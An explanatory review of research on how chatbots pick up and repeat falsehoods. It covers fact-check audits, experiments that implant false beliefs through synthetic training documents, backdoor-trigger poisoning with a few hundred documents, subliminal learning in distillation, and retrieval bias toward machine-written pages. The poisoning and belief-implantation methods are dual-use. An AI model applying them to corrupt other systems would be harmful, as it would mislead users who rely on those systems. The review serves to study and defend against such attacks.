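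An answer counted as a debunk only if it began by correcting the falsehood, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, well above the 48% in the 2025 audit. But the new trial used fewer chatbots and no malign prompts, so comparing the two figures does not reliably show progress.

To compare AI answers with ordinary search, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of links failed only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than the links, even though this standard favoured the links. The search engines' AI summaries failed more often than the links, though they debunked most of the claims overall. Google's summaries usually debunked the claims, DuckDuckGo's did so less often, and Bing's did so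 less than half the time. Google showed a summary for all but three questions, and Bing showed one for fewer than half.

The companies' products draw on much the same web, but some rejected claims that others accepted, so the way a system selects and weighs pages must matter as well as the sources themselves. Source quality did make a difference. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper which found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

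Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, reported much less encouraging results that month. Since February 2026, its reporters had been asking models about claims they were checking, once just before publishing their own articles and again afterwards. They used ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini, and logged 39 major errors in the first five months. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate to compare with NPR's.

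This trial is a rough test of the data-void explanation because the models were questioned before Full Fact had published an article on the claim and again a few days later, when it had. Several models then corrected themselves, often citing the new article. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window changed its answer. The same model can answer differently by chance, so one change proves little, but the citations make it likely that the fact-checks helped.

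They did not always help. Six of the 39 errors came after publication, and in five of those a model repeated its earlier mistake. Grok, for instance, kept describing a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. In the sixth case, it corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

An earlier experiment suggests that giving a model a reliable source may not stop an unreliable one from influencing it. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, had four models summarise a pair of sources, one reliable and one not. In one test, Reddit was paired with Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times or Wikipedia, and the models were told to ignore the unreliable source. Reddit still influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries, depending on the model and the pair.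 A language model graded the summaries, and newer models may do better.

Weak sources are also a poor explanation for some of the errors on Full Fact's list. Of the 33 errors from before publication, 27 concerned pictures or videos, and the models sometimes gave unrelated wrong answers about the same one. When shown an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Grok called it real, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale. Systems that relied on the same bad page would probably give the same answer, so these look more like separate guesses.

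The companies objected to the method. OpenAI noted that Full Fact had reached the models through a developers' interface rather than the consumer product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its own website consistently debunked the claims when it retested them. But Google ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then published fact-checks were available for many of the claims.

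### When machines fill the void

People who see a rumour mill reply that a language model may have written the bad pages that fill a data void, in which case a chatbot that repeats them is repeating another AI system's output. Sadeghi describes such a cycle in NewsGuard's audit of July 2024, in which ten chatbots repeated stories from a Russian operation called Storm-1516 in 31.75% of their answers. The chatbots treated propaganda fronts produced partly with AI, such as the "Boston Times", as local newspapers.

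Whether this counts as one AI passing false information to another depends on who made the claim. People devised the Storm-1516 stories, and chatbots would probably have repeated them even if people had written every word. Euronews (2025) reports a similar case from Moldova, in which six chatbots repeated a false claim that the speaker of parliament had insulted his own people. The evidence was a fake news report with an AI-generated recording of his voice, but a person presumably asked for the forgery.

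The Apollo-9 comes closer. Its inventor made up the impossible features, and the program made up the customers and the top ranking. If the chatbots recommended the tracker because of that ranking, they took a false claim from another machine. The broadcast doesn't show whether they did, because nobody tried the same experiment with the features alone.

Even when a person starts the story, machine writing makes it cheaper to fill a void. China Media Project reports that three months of a GEO service starts at 3,600 yuan, about $520. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model, could fill many voids without anyone intending to deceive. Chatbot answers can also become sources. According to Sadeghi, NewsGuard has documented Russian and Chinese state media quoting chatbots to support otherwise unsubstantiated stories, which puts the answers back on the web for other systems to retrieve.

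The weak-source view can explain most of these cases, because a search tool returns a bad page no matter who wrote it. Whether search tools favour machine-written pages is a separate question that experiments can answer. The two views differ mainly over false claims that begin inside a model. The audits provide little evidence about those, because NewsGuard, Full Fact and the academic team all started from falsehoods that somebody had already identified. The Estonian Language Institute's benchmark of resistance to Russian propaganda, which Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes, also starts from known falsehoods.

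A chatbot may do well on such claims because it can find a rebuttal. No rebuttal exists for a falsehood that nobody has noticed, so failure rates there could be much higher. They could also be lower, since auditors pick claims that propagandists have worked hard to spread. Audits cannot include inventions that have gone unnoticed, as the accusation against Turley would have if Volokh had not checked ChatGPT's answer.

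## Does a false claim in training data become a belief?

Chatbots don't cite their training data, so auditing them reveals little about its effects. Researchers instead train their own models on text that contains known falsehoods and compare them with models trained on true or neutral text.

Researchers often use the word "belief" for a claim that a model has taken up. The word describes the model's behaviour and doesn't imply consciousness. A model believes a claim if it states the claim as true and reasons from it across varied questions, rather than only reciting one familiar sentence.

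### How repetition changes what a model says

Developers first train a model on the full corpus, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions. Both stages adjust the model's weights in the same basic way.

Suppose a corpus usually completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but in a share *q* of cases with "Marseille". Let *p* be the probability the model gives to "Marseille". In training, each false example raises the model's score for "Marseille" in proportion to 1 − *p*, and each true example lowers it in proportion to *p*. These changes balance when *q*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*)*p*, which simplifies to *p* = *q*. The calculation depends on how often each answer appears, not on whether it is true, so in this simple case the model ends up repeating the falsehood about as often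 as the corpus does.

Real models start with knowledge from earlier training and use the same weights for many sentences. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested how the frequency of false claims affects four models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They continued training the models on text about 52 well-known facts, in styles from social media posts to academic prose, and varied the share of the text that gave a wrong answer, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal.

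When a tenth of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the text was false, and to more than 55% when nine-tenths or more was. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones. Models also tended to favor the correct answer through a long stretch of training, then switch to the false one within a short stretch.

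### Why consistent errors are easier to learn

Equally frequent errors can have different effects. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another. Krestnikov compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all the wrong solutions the errors could have produced. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

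With random errors, the correct solution scored 59% in a model of 86 million parameters, though smaller models showed no preference for it. With the consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. It scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

Two experiments by Krestnikov did not support the explanation they were designed to establish, that a model can learn a rule as a pattern but has to memorise random errors one by one. Models also slightly favoured the truth over another kind of false rule, so they can favour the truth even when an error is consistent. In larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, however, the share of correct answers fell from 55% to 43% when the models could learn which wrong answer to expect.

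If this carries over from mathematics to ordinary claims, a hundred copies of one invented rumour should be easier for the next model to learn than a hundred separately invented rumours about the same person. Copies all give the same details, while separate inventions tend to differ in theirs, as the two stories about Turley did.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues investigated whether a model trained on false documents merely repeats them. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents set in a world where the claim was true. They then fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the documents for most of the experiments, so Meta's model was learning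 falsehoods from the output of Anthropic's, although people had chosen the falsehoods.

The team measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that only indirectly involve it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment.
- **Robustness** is whether the belief survives a challenge. The team told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a text, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
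- **Internal representation** is whether the claim resembles a true one inside the model. To test this, the team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and sort statements into true and false.

Most of the implanted claims did well on the first two measures, since the models used them in practical tasks and usually defended them in debate. A model that had only been given a claim in its instructions also used it, but often abandoned it under pressure. More time to think made little difference. One reasoning model noted that the common advice was 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

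Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Standard probes classed most of the implanted claims as true, but a stricter kind, designed to find any consistent difference from genuine knowledge, still picked out most of them. It missed every claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about somewhat earlier events.

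Slocum and colleagues tested what made the documents effective by starting with poor ones, which contradicted the invented world, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with one another or stating the claim more directly greatly increased belief, while making them more realistic had much less effect. Apparent credibility also had little effect. Belief stayed about the same whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none, though replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered it on some tests.

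In this setting, a consistent story with no particular source worked as well as one attributed to a famous university. This suggests that models may not discount disreputable sources by themselves, but developers can still remove or down-weight bad sites before training.

Claims that were more plausible to begin with were easier to implant. The probability that the model gave to the false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most tests. An accusation against a little-known person is plausible in this sense, because little of the model's other training text contradicts it. A data void could therefore make a claim easier to implant in training, as well as easier to retrieve.

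### When a model gives the false answer but does not use it

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found much shallower effects. They trained eight models of up to 48 billion parameters on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact, and trained matching models on the true versions. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

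The models then played a game. Each answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight city cards. If the models had reasoned from the false claim, the rule would usually have picked the false capital. It picked that card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for the models trained on true statements.

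Beyond those choices, the false training also made the rule find the true capital less often for every model, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers could lead to a third city. For the smallest model, which was trained on half as many statements, the result switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 games, but in 26 of those the model still got the fact right when asked directly.

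Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggest why their models went further than Tian and Rizoiu's. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, writing them from more varied prompts had little effect on the models' answers to direct questions but greatly increased their use of the claim in related tasks. Tian and Rizoiu's statements came from templates. Most of their models were also much smaller, and the capital of France is the kind of basic fact that Slocum and colleagues found hard to overwrite. A web rumour that people and chatbots retell in many forms is probably closer to the varied documents, if the retellings agree on the main point.

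### Training on text that denies the claim

Much of the text on the web about a well-known falsehood corrects it. *Negation Neglect* (May 2026) reports that models trained on documents that call a claim false often come to believe it anyway. This training raised the models' rate of belief in the claim from 2.5% to 88.6%, nearly as high as the 92.4% reached when the documents carried no warnings.

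Models came to believe a false claim even when separate sentences warned that it was false, but not when the negation was inside the claim itself, as in "did not win". This is probably because of how models are trained. If a document warns that a story is false and then states that someone won a race, training still rewards the model for predicting "won" after that person's name. When a user later asks who won, the warning is not in the context window, and the model continues with the words it has learned to associate with the name. If the document says "did not win" instead, those words include the negation, so the model is never trained to produce the false version.

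Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment fits this account. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said they had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, and repeated each run three times. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text.

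When the models trained on the misleading posts were asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, 15 of 36 answers contained the claim that people had been arrested for arson. The claim appeared in 3 of 36 answers after training on the corrected posts and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Here, changing the account itself prevented most of these claims.

In a further test, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that reported "arrests for arson" led to false assertions of arrests in 58.3% of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that described charges over alleged deliberate fires produced none, even with the inflated number. In the first test, only seven of the 15 false answers contained the original figure, 183. Others reported 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so a developer who searched a model's answers for 183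 would have missed more than half of the false ones.

A correction may therefore help less in training than it did in Full Fact's trial, where models could retrieve it as they answered. An article that repeats a rumour in full to deny it, as Turley's column did, could reinforce the rumour during training. It is unclear whether a few such articles would matter in a full corpus, since the experiments used many documents about the same claim.

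### How far dilution protects a model

The main weakness of this evidence as a guide to the web is that the training text was so heavily focused on the claims being tested. Half of the documents that Slocum and colleagues used for training supported the false claim, and Churina and colleagues trained only on text about the facts in question. A real rumour is mixed with trillions of words about everything else, and the model usually goes through more training afterwards. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports that models forget newly learned facts along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly.

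Diluting facts with enough other text can keep a model from learning them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. Below the threshold, more training barely helped. One smaller model still had near-zero accuracy after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

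Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its prediction errors more by learning common patterns of language than by storing rare facts, so it stores facts only once they appear often enough in the training data. Larger models store facts that appear less often. The result probably overstates the protection against a single rumour, because the models had to divide their capacity among hundreds of thousands of biographies. When the team kept only a random subset, so that each remaining biography appeared more often, the models memorised more biographies.

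In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a small number of harmful documents. About 250 such documents had a similar effect at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The experiment is often cited as evidence that dilution offers no protection.

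However, this study tested hidden triggers, not false facts. The models learned to behave abnormally when a particular phrase appeared and normally otherwise. Nothing else in the corpus contradicts a trigger, because the phrase does not occur elsewhere. But true statements contradict a false claim about the capital of France, and a larger corpus contains more of those statements. The result may apply to a claim about someone nobody else has written about, but Souly and colleagues did not test that. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the triggers.

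*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a claim diluted in a large body of training text. The team pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, of which 0.001% to 0.1% was short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave new statements favouring the promoted company a higher probability than the same statements with the names swapped.

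The rate at which the largest model favoured the promoted company rose from 52.5% to 63.7% at the lowest dose and 71.5% at the highest. The team then fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions, as developers do before releasing a chatbot. The fine-tuning text mentioned none of the planted claims, yet most of the effect disappeared. The largest model now favoured the company only 2 to 3 percentage points more often than a clean model, whatever the dose. The smallest kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose.

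This is reassuring for anyone worried about slanted judgements like those about Kevin Roose, but it covers only opinions about three pairs of companies. Fine-tuning a model to be helpful and safe may suppress one-sided recommendations more than it suppresses factual errors. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a less reassuring study, in which Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when false information made up 0.001% of the dataset, harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

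| Study | What the text contained | Share of the training text | Largest model (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | Varied documents supporting one false claim | Half of the documents | 70 billion | Lasting belief in most claims |
| Churina and colleagues | Wrong answers to 52 questions | 10% to 100% | 7 billion | False answers from 5% to about 64% of the time |
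| Tian and Rizoiu (bushfires) | Misleading Facebook posts | 1.76% | Not compared by size | False story in 15 of 36 answers |
| Graf and colleagues | Praise for one company over a rival | 0.001% to 0.1% | 1.3 billion | Clear shift, mostly gone after instruction tuning |
| Souly and colleagues | Hidden triggers, not false facts | As little as 0.00016% | 13 billion | Similar effect at every size |

A small percentage of the training data can include a lot of repetition. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% was roughly 520,000 tokens. With 40 short passages of perhaps 50 tokens each, every passage appeared about 260 times. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Slocum and colleagues, whose models had already finished pretraining, typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, before belief appeared.

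These figures come from different models and tests, so they give only a rough idea of scale. They suggest that a false accusation on a few dozen pages is unlikely to become a firm belief through pretraining alone. A network as large as Pravda could publish enough text about a single claim to make it a firm belief, if the text got through the developers' filters.

To estimate how often their passages would get through one openly published set of filters, Graf and colleagues added them to copies of web pages. Of the pages that still contained a passage after text extraction, only 5.5% survived the remaining steps. This supports the view that filtering keeps the spread small, although the filters checked language and general quality, not truth. Pages with ordinary comments in the same places survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%. A falsehood in well-written prose on a respectable page would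 presumably survive more often.

### Training on another model's output

Developers' own training methods can undo this dilution. In distillation, a common way to make a smaller or cheaper model, they train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written or rephrased. If a teacher repeats a false claim consistently, the student gets it in the concentrated form that is most effective in experiments. Rewriting does not reliably remove such claims. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite their planted text, about two-thirds of the slanted claims survived.

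A developer can read the teacher's text and remove errors that somebody recognises, but research on subliminal learning suggests that some traits can pass through text that shows no recognisable sign of them. Cloud and colleagues, who first described the effect in 2025, told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was often more likely to name the teacher's.

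*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves. In the most striking case, a student trained on numbers from a teacher primed to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. When the teacher favoured pandas, a simple classifier could hardly distinguish its numbers from an ordinary model's.

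The effect was weaker for chess moves than for numbers, and some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. Of the three models, Alibaba's Qwen showed the strongest effect, Google's Gemma a weaker one and Mistral's Ministral almost none.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments with freely available models, subliminal learning was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student getting the same standing instructions in the test as in training. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with matching instructions, but with no instructions it did so in only 12.9%,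 not far above the original 8.9%. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies.

Subliminal learning also does not occur when the teacher and student come from different original models, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). This limit matters more for rumours that pass between companies. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's preference shifts its internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Those changes push a student with the same original weights in the same direction, but are unlikely to have that effect on a student with different weights.

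That would rule out most transmission between rival companies' chatbots, and also the usual case of a large model teaching a smaller one, since the two start from different weights. A company that trains successive versions from one original model would be at greater risk of it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering by meaning may not be enough in that case, and cites work in which hidden traits survived even faithful paraphrasing of the teacher's text.

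The traits in these experiments were preferences and a general tendency to misbehave. None tested whether a specific claim, such as an accusation against a named person, can pass through unrelated numbers. In distillation, such a claim would more plausibly pass through the ordinary text of the teacher's answers. A developer could find it there, but only if they knew it was false.

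## Do search tools favour machine-written pages?

A claim that appears on only a few dozen pages probably has little effect on a model's weights, but a search tool can put one of those pages into the model's context window when a user asks a question. The tool selects perhaps ten passages out of billions. If it favours machine-written text, one system's errors are more likely to end up in another's answers.

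### From the index to the citation

A page first has to enter the search tool's index, a stored copy of the web that software has cut into passages and organised for fast lookup. When a user asks a question, the chatbot often writes its own search query, and a fast program picks a hundred or so candidates from the index. A slower model, the re-ranker, then compares each candidate with the query and reorders the list. The chatbot answers from the top few and can cite them.

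The first step usually works in one of two ways. One is keyword ranking, which scores a passage by the query words it contains. In BM25, a widely used formula, a word that occurs in *n* of *N* passages has a weight of log((*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)). In a collection of a million passages, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has a weight of about 6.9, and one that occurs in 400,000 has a weight of about 0.4. BM25 multiplies each weight by a term that grows with the word's count in the passage but soon levels off. With typical settings, ten uses count for slightly less than twice as much as one. A page therefore gains more from containing many of the rare words that people search for than from repeating one of them.

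The alternative is dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a passage can score well even if it shares no words with the query.

Neither score measures truth, so a false page can be retrieved as easily as a true one on the same topic. Several things can still stop it. The search company can refuse to index the site, which protects every later answer from it, although operators such as those of the Pravda network keep adding new sites. The re-ranker can push a poor page down the list, and the answering model can leave out a claim that the other passages contradict. The user can also open the citation and check, but this protects only one answer.

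### A thousand questions and twenty added pages

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the South Korean search company NAVER, followed machine-written pages through most of these stages in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries, and used Google to find ten web pages for each. They then added machine-written pages one at a time, up to twenty per question. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote those pages and answered the questions. BM25 ranked the pages in one version of the test, and GPT-5-nano ranked them in the other.

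The team measured three contamination rates. The pool rate is the machine-written share of the pages available for a question. It rose from zero to 67%, or 20 pages out of 30. The exposure and citation rates are the machine-written shares of the ten top-ranked pages and of the pages the answer cited, respectively.

Some of the added pages imitated content farms, which publish cheap articles to attract search traffic. To make each one, the model blended a random selection of the original pages into a new article, with instructions to act as a search-optimisation specialist and include rare keywords from the originals. The other added pages were deliberately false. For these, the model wrote a clickbait article without seeing the originals, then replaced facts in it with plausible wrong ones.

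| Pages added per question | Pool rate | Exposure rate (keyword / model ranking) | Citation rate (keyword / model ranking) | Correct answers (keyword / model ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 10 content-farm | 50% | 68.1% / 76.0% | 76.8% / 78.5% | 69.1% / 70.9% |
| 20 content-farm | 67% | 81.0% / 80.0% | 87.0% / 81.7% | 67.7% / 70.2% |
| 10 deliberately false | 50% | 24.3% / under 0.1% | 0.1% / 0% | 66.8% / 69.0% |
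| 20 deliberately false | 67% | 19.0% / 0.1% | 0.5% / 0% | 65.6% / 67.9% |

When two-thirds of the pool was machine-written, the content-farm pages made up about 80% of the top ten results. Random ranking would have given them about two-thirds. The result is unsurprising for BM25, because its formula rewards rare keywords and the pages contained them.

The answers were about as accurate as before. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged 66.8% of the content-farm pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. Many of the originals that failed were probably not false, because a page can cover a topic without answering the question. An article that blends several pages is more likely to include the answer. In this test, a system that relied mostly on machine-written pages was not relying on worse information, so the 80% figure does not measure exposure to falsehood.

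The system's evidence became less varied. Yu and colleagues call the result "deceptively healthy" because accuracy held up while nearly all the evidence came from one model's rewriting. Ten articles blended from the same few pages look like ten sources that agree. If one of the original pages contained an error, several of the articles could repeat it, and the answering model would have less reason to reject it. This possibility supports the rumour-mill view, but the experiment did not measure how often errors spread this way.

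The pages written to be false did much worse. Under BM25, a keyword ranking method, they made up 19% to 24% of the top ten results, which Yu and colleagues describe as a critical vulnerability. But they made up half to two-thirds of the pool, so even BM25 selected them much less often than random choice would have. GPT-5-mini also judged 38.4% of them correct. If the pages that reached the top ten were typical, only about 12% to 15% of the top results were wrong. Model-based ranking kept out almost all the pages written to be false, and the answers rarely cited those that remained.

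With keyword ranking, the share of correct answers fell by 2.6 percentage points. Much of that drop could be chance, because with model-based ranking, accuracy moved between 66.6% and 69.0% from round to round even though almost no false pages reached the top ten.

These results support the view that filtering keeps errors from spreading far, but the test was fairly easy. For every question, the false pages had to compete with ten ordinary web pages, so no question concerned a data void. The false pages also lacked the keywords that helped the content-farm pages. The team did not test an article with all the right keywords and a single wrong fact, which a model might produce by making a mistake when summarising real pages. A re-ranker that can reject clumsy inventions might miss such an article.

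Model-based ranking is also expensive to run at scale, so Yu and colleagues suggest checking pages before they enter the index, for instance by flagging fluent text that attributes few of its claims to a source. They have not tested this, and it might exclude many accurate pages.

### Ranking bias towards machine text

The content-farm pages had better keywords and more complete answers than the originals. Researchers have separately studied whether ranking software places machine-written text above human-written text with the same content.

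Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* that search tools often favour machine-written text, an effect they named source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite more than 100,000 passages from scientific abstracts and Wikipedia without changing their meaning, then ran searches over the originals and rewrites together. On the scientific abstracts, a dense retriever called Contriever put a relevant machine-written passage first for 31% of queries and a relevant human one first for 24%. BM25 favoured human text, with 26.7% for human passages and 21% for machine-written ones. Adding a re-ranker called monoT5 after BM25 reversed that preference, giving 39.7% for machine text and 19.7% for human text.

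Dai and colleagues thought the cause might be perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of one in ten, the passage's perplexity is 10. Text written by a language model tends to have low perplexity, and *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that retrievers overrate such text because they are built on language models.

Later tests confirmed the bias but cast doubt on that explanation. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that all the dense retrievers in the original experiment had the same kind of training. Developers usually fine-tune a retriever on MS MARCO, a dataset in which people have marked passages that answer each query, and the retriever learns to score those passages above others.

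When Xion and Nejdl tested Contriever without fine-tuning it on MS MARCO, it favoured the human versions of the scientific abstracts, by 27.7% to 22.7%. Other retrievers without this fine-tuning favoured human text on either the abstracts or Wikipedia, and machine text on the other. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO moved most of them towards machine text.

Changing the training text could reverse the preference. Contriever fine-tuned on human-written Wikipedia passages ranked the human version first for 41.7% of queries and the machine version first for 14.6%. After fine-tuning on machine rewrites of the same passages, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. Most of the other retrievers also favoured machine text after the same training. As more of the web becomes machine-written, companies that train retrievers on recent pages may strengthen the bias without meaning to.

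To test the perplexity explanation, Xion and Nejdl used each retriever itself to measure how predictable the two versions of a passage were. The more predictable version got the higher score only about half the time, as it would by chance.

A larger test from the same year suggests another cause, the way retrievers are trained. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers with large-scale MS MARCO-style training favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, although nine of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight, which included general-purpose models, showed no consistent preference.

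The team found that the passages people had marked as relevant were more predictable than the rest of MS MARCO and used slightly more specific words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever can therefore learn to treat these traits as signs of relevance, which would favour machine-written text. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is, seems to be only a small part of this. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in size, which would account for about a thousandth of the variation.

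If retrievers use polish as a shortcut, training that makes it useless should reduce the bias. Huang and colleagues trained retrievers to distinguish the right passage for a query only from passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, which should be equally polished. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered machine text's share of the top five places from about 55% to about 51%, counting higher places more, but the retrievers became somewhat worse at finding relevant passages. The team also estimated the direction in which machine rewriting shifts a passage's list of numbers and removed that component. This cut the bias in five existing retrievers by between a third and nine-tenths, without retraining.

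Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, show that keyword ranking formulas favour passages that use words in proportions closest to those of the queries. People wrote the queries in earlier tests, so the formulas favoured human text. When GPT-4 rephrased the queries, this preference weakened and sometimes reversed. On a collection of forum answers, BM25's preference for human text fell from 0.37 to 0.01, on a scale from −1 (entirely machine) to 1 (entirely human). Chatbots often write their own queries, so keyword ranking may favour human text less in AI search than in ordinary search.

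*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports a test that found no bias towards machine-written text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and a ranker called RankT5 scored both versions. Most scores barely changed, and increases were about as common as decreases. A stronger Gemini model that judged relevance did not favour the rewrites either, though Google had also made the model that wrote them.

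RankT5 had also learned from relevance labels, so this result does not fully fit the training explanation. The findings may differ partly because Balog and colleagues measured how much each score changed, whereas the other teams recorded which twin ranked higher. Two passages with the same meaning get nearly equal scores, so a tiny preference can decide their order. On the web, competing pages differ in content, length and reputation, so a tiny preference would matter less often.

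Many dense retrievers therefore seem to have a modest bias towards machine-written text because of how developers train them. This partly supports the rumour-mill view, because a machine-written page containing an error can gain a small advantage over an equally relevant and accurate human page. It does not show that search tools favour falsehood, since all the rewrites were supposed to keep the original meaning.

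### When a chatbot retrieves its own answers

Ranking determines which pages the answering model receives, but the model selects which to use. Druck and Smith studied that selection by having models retrieve articles based on their own earlier answers. They took 1,019 questions and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had cited for them in January 2026. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times from the pages supplied. It then expanded one or more answers into online articles, which joined or replaced the original pages for the next round.

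They ran 1,528 of these simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 79.6% ended in what they call RAG collapse. RAG stands for "retrieval-augmented generation", which means answering from retrieved documents. For questions that compare things such as products or restaurants, collapse meant that all ten answers in a round listed exactly the same ones. For more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, it meant that every pair of answers the researchers sampled were paraphrases of each other.

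One question was about the best current streamers on Twitch, a video site. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only two. After five rounds of replacing one page at a time, every name appeared either in all the answers or in none. One streamer went from half the answers to all of them. In another simulation, the game *Half-Life* was in every list of the best video games at first and in none by the end. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different sets of names, so which ones remained depended partly on chance.

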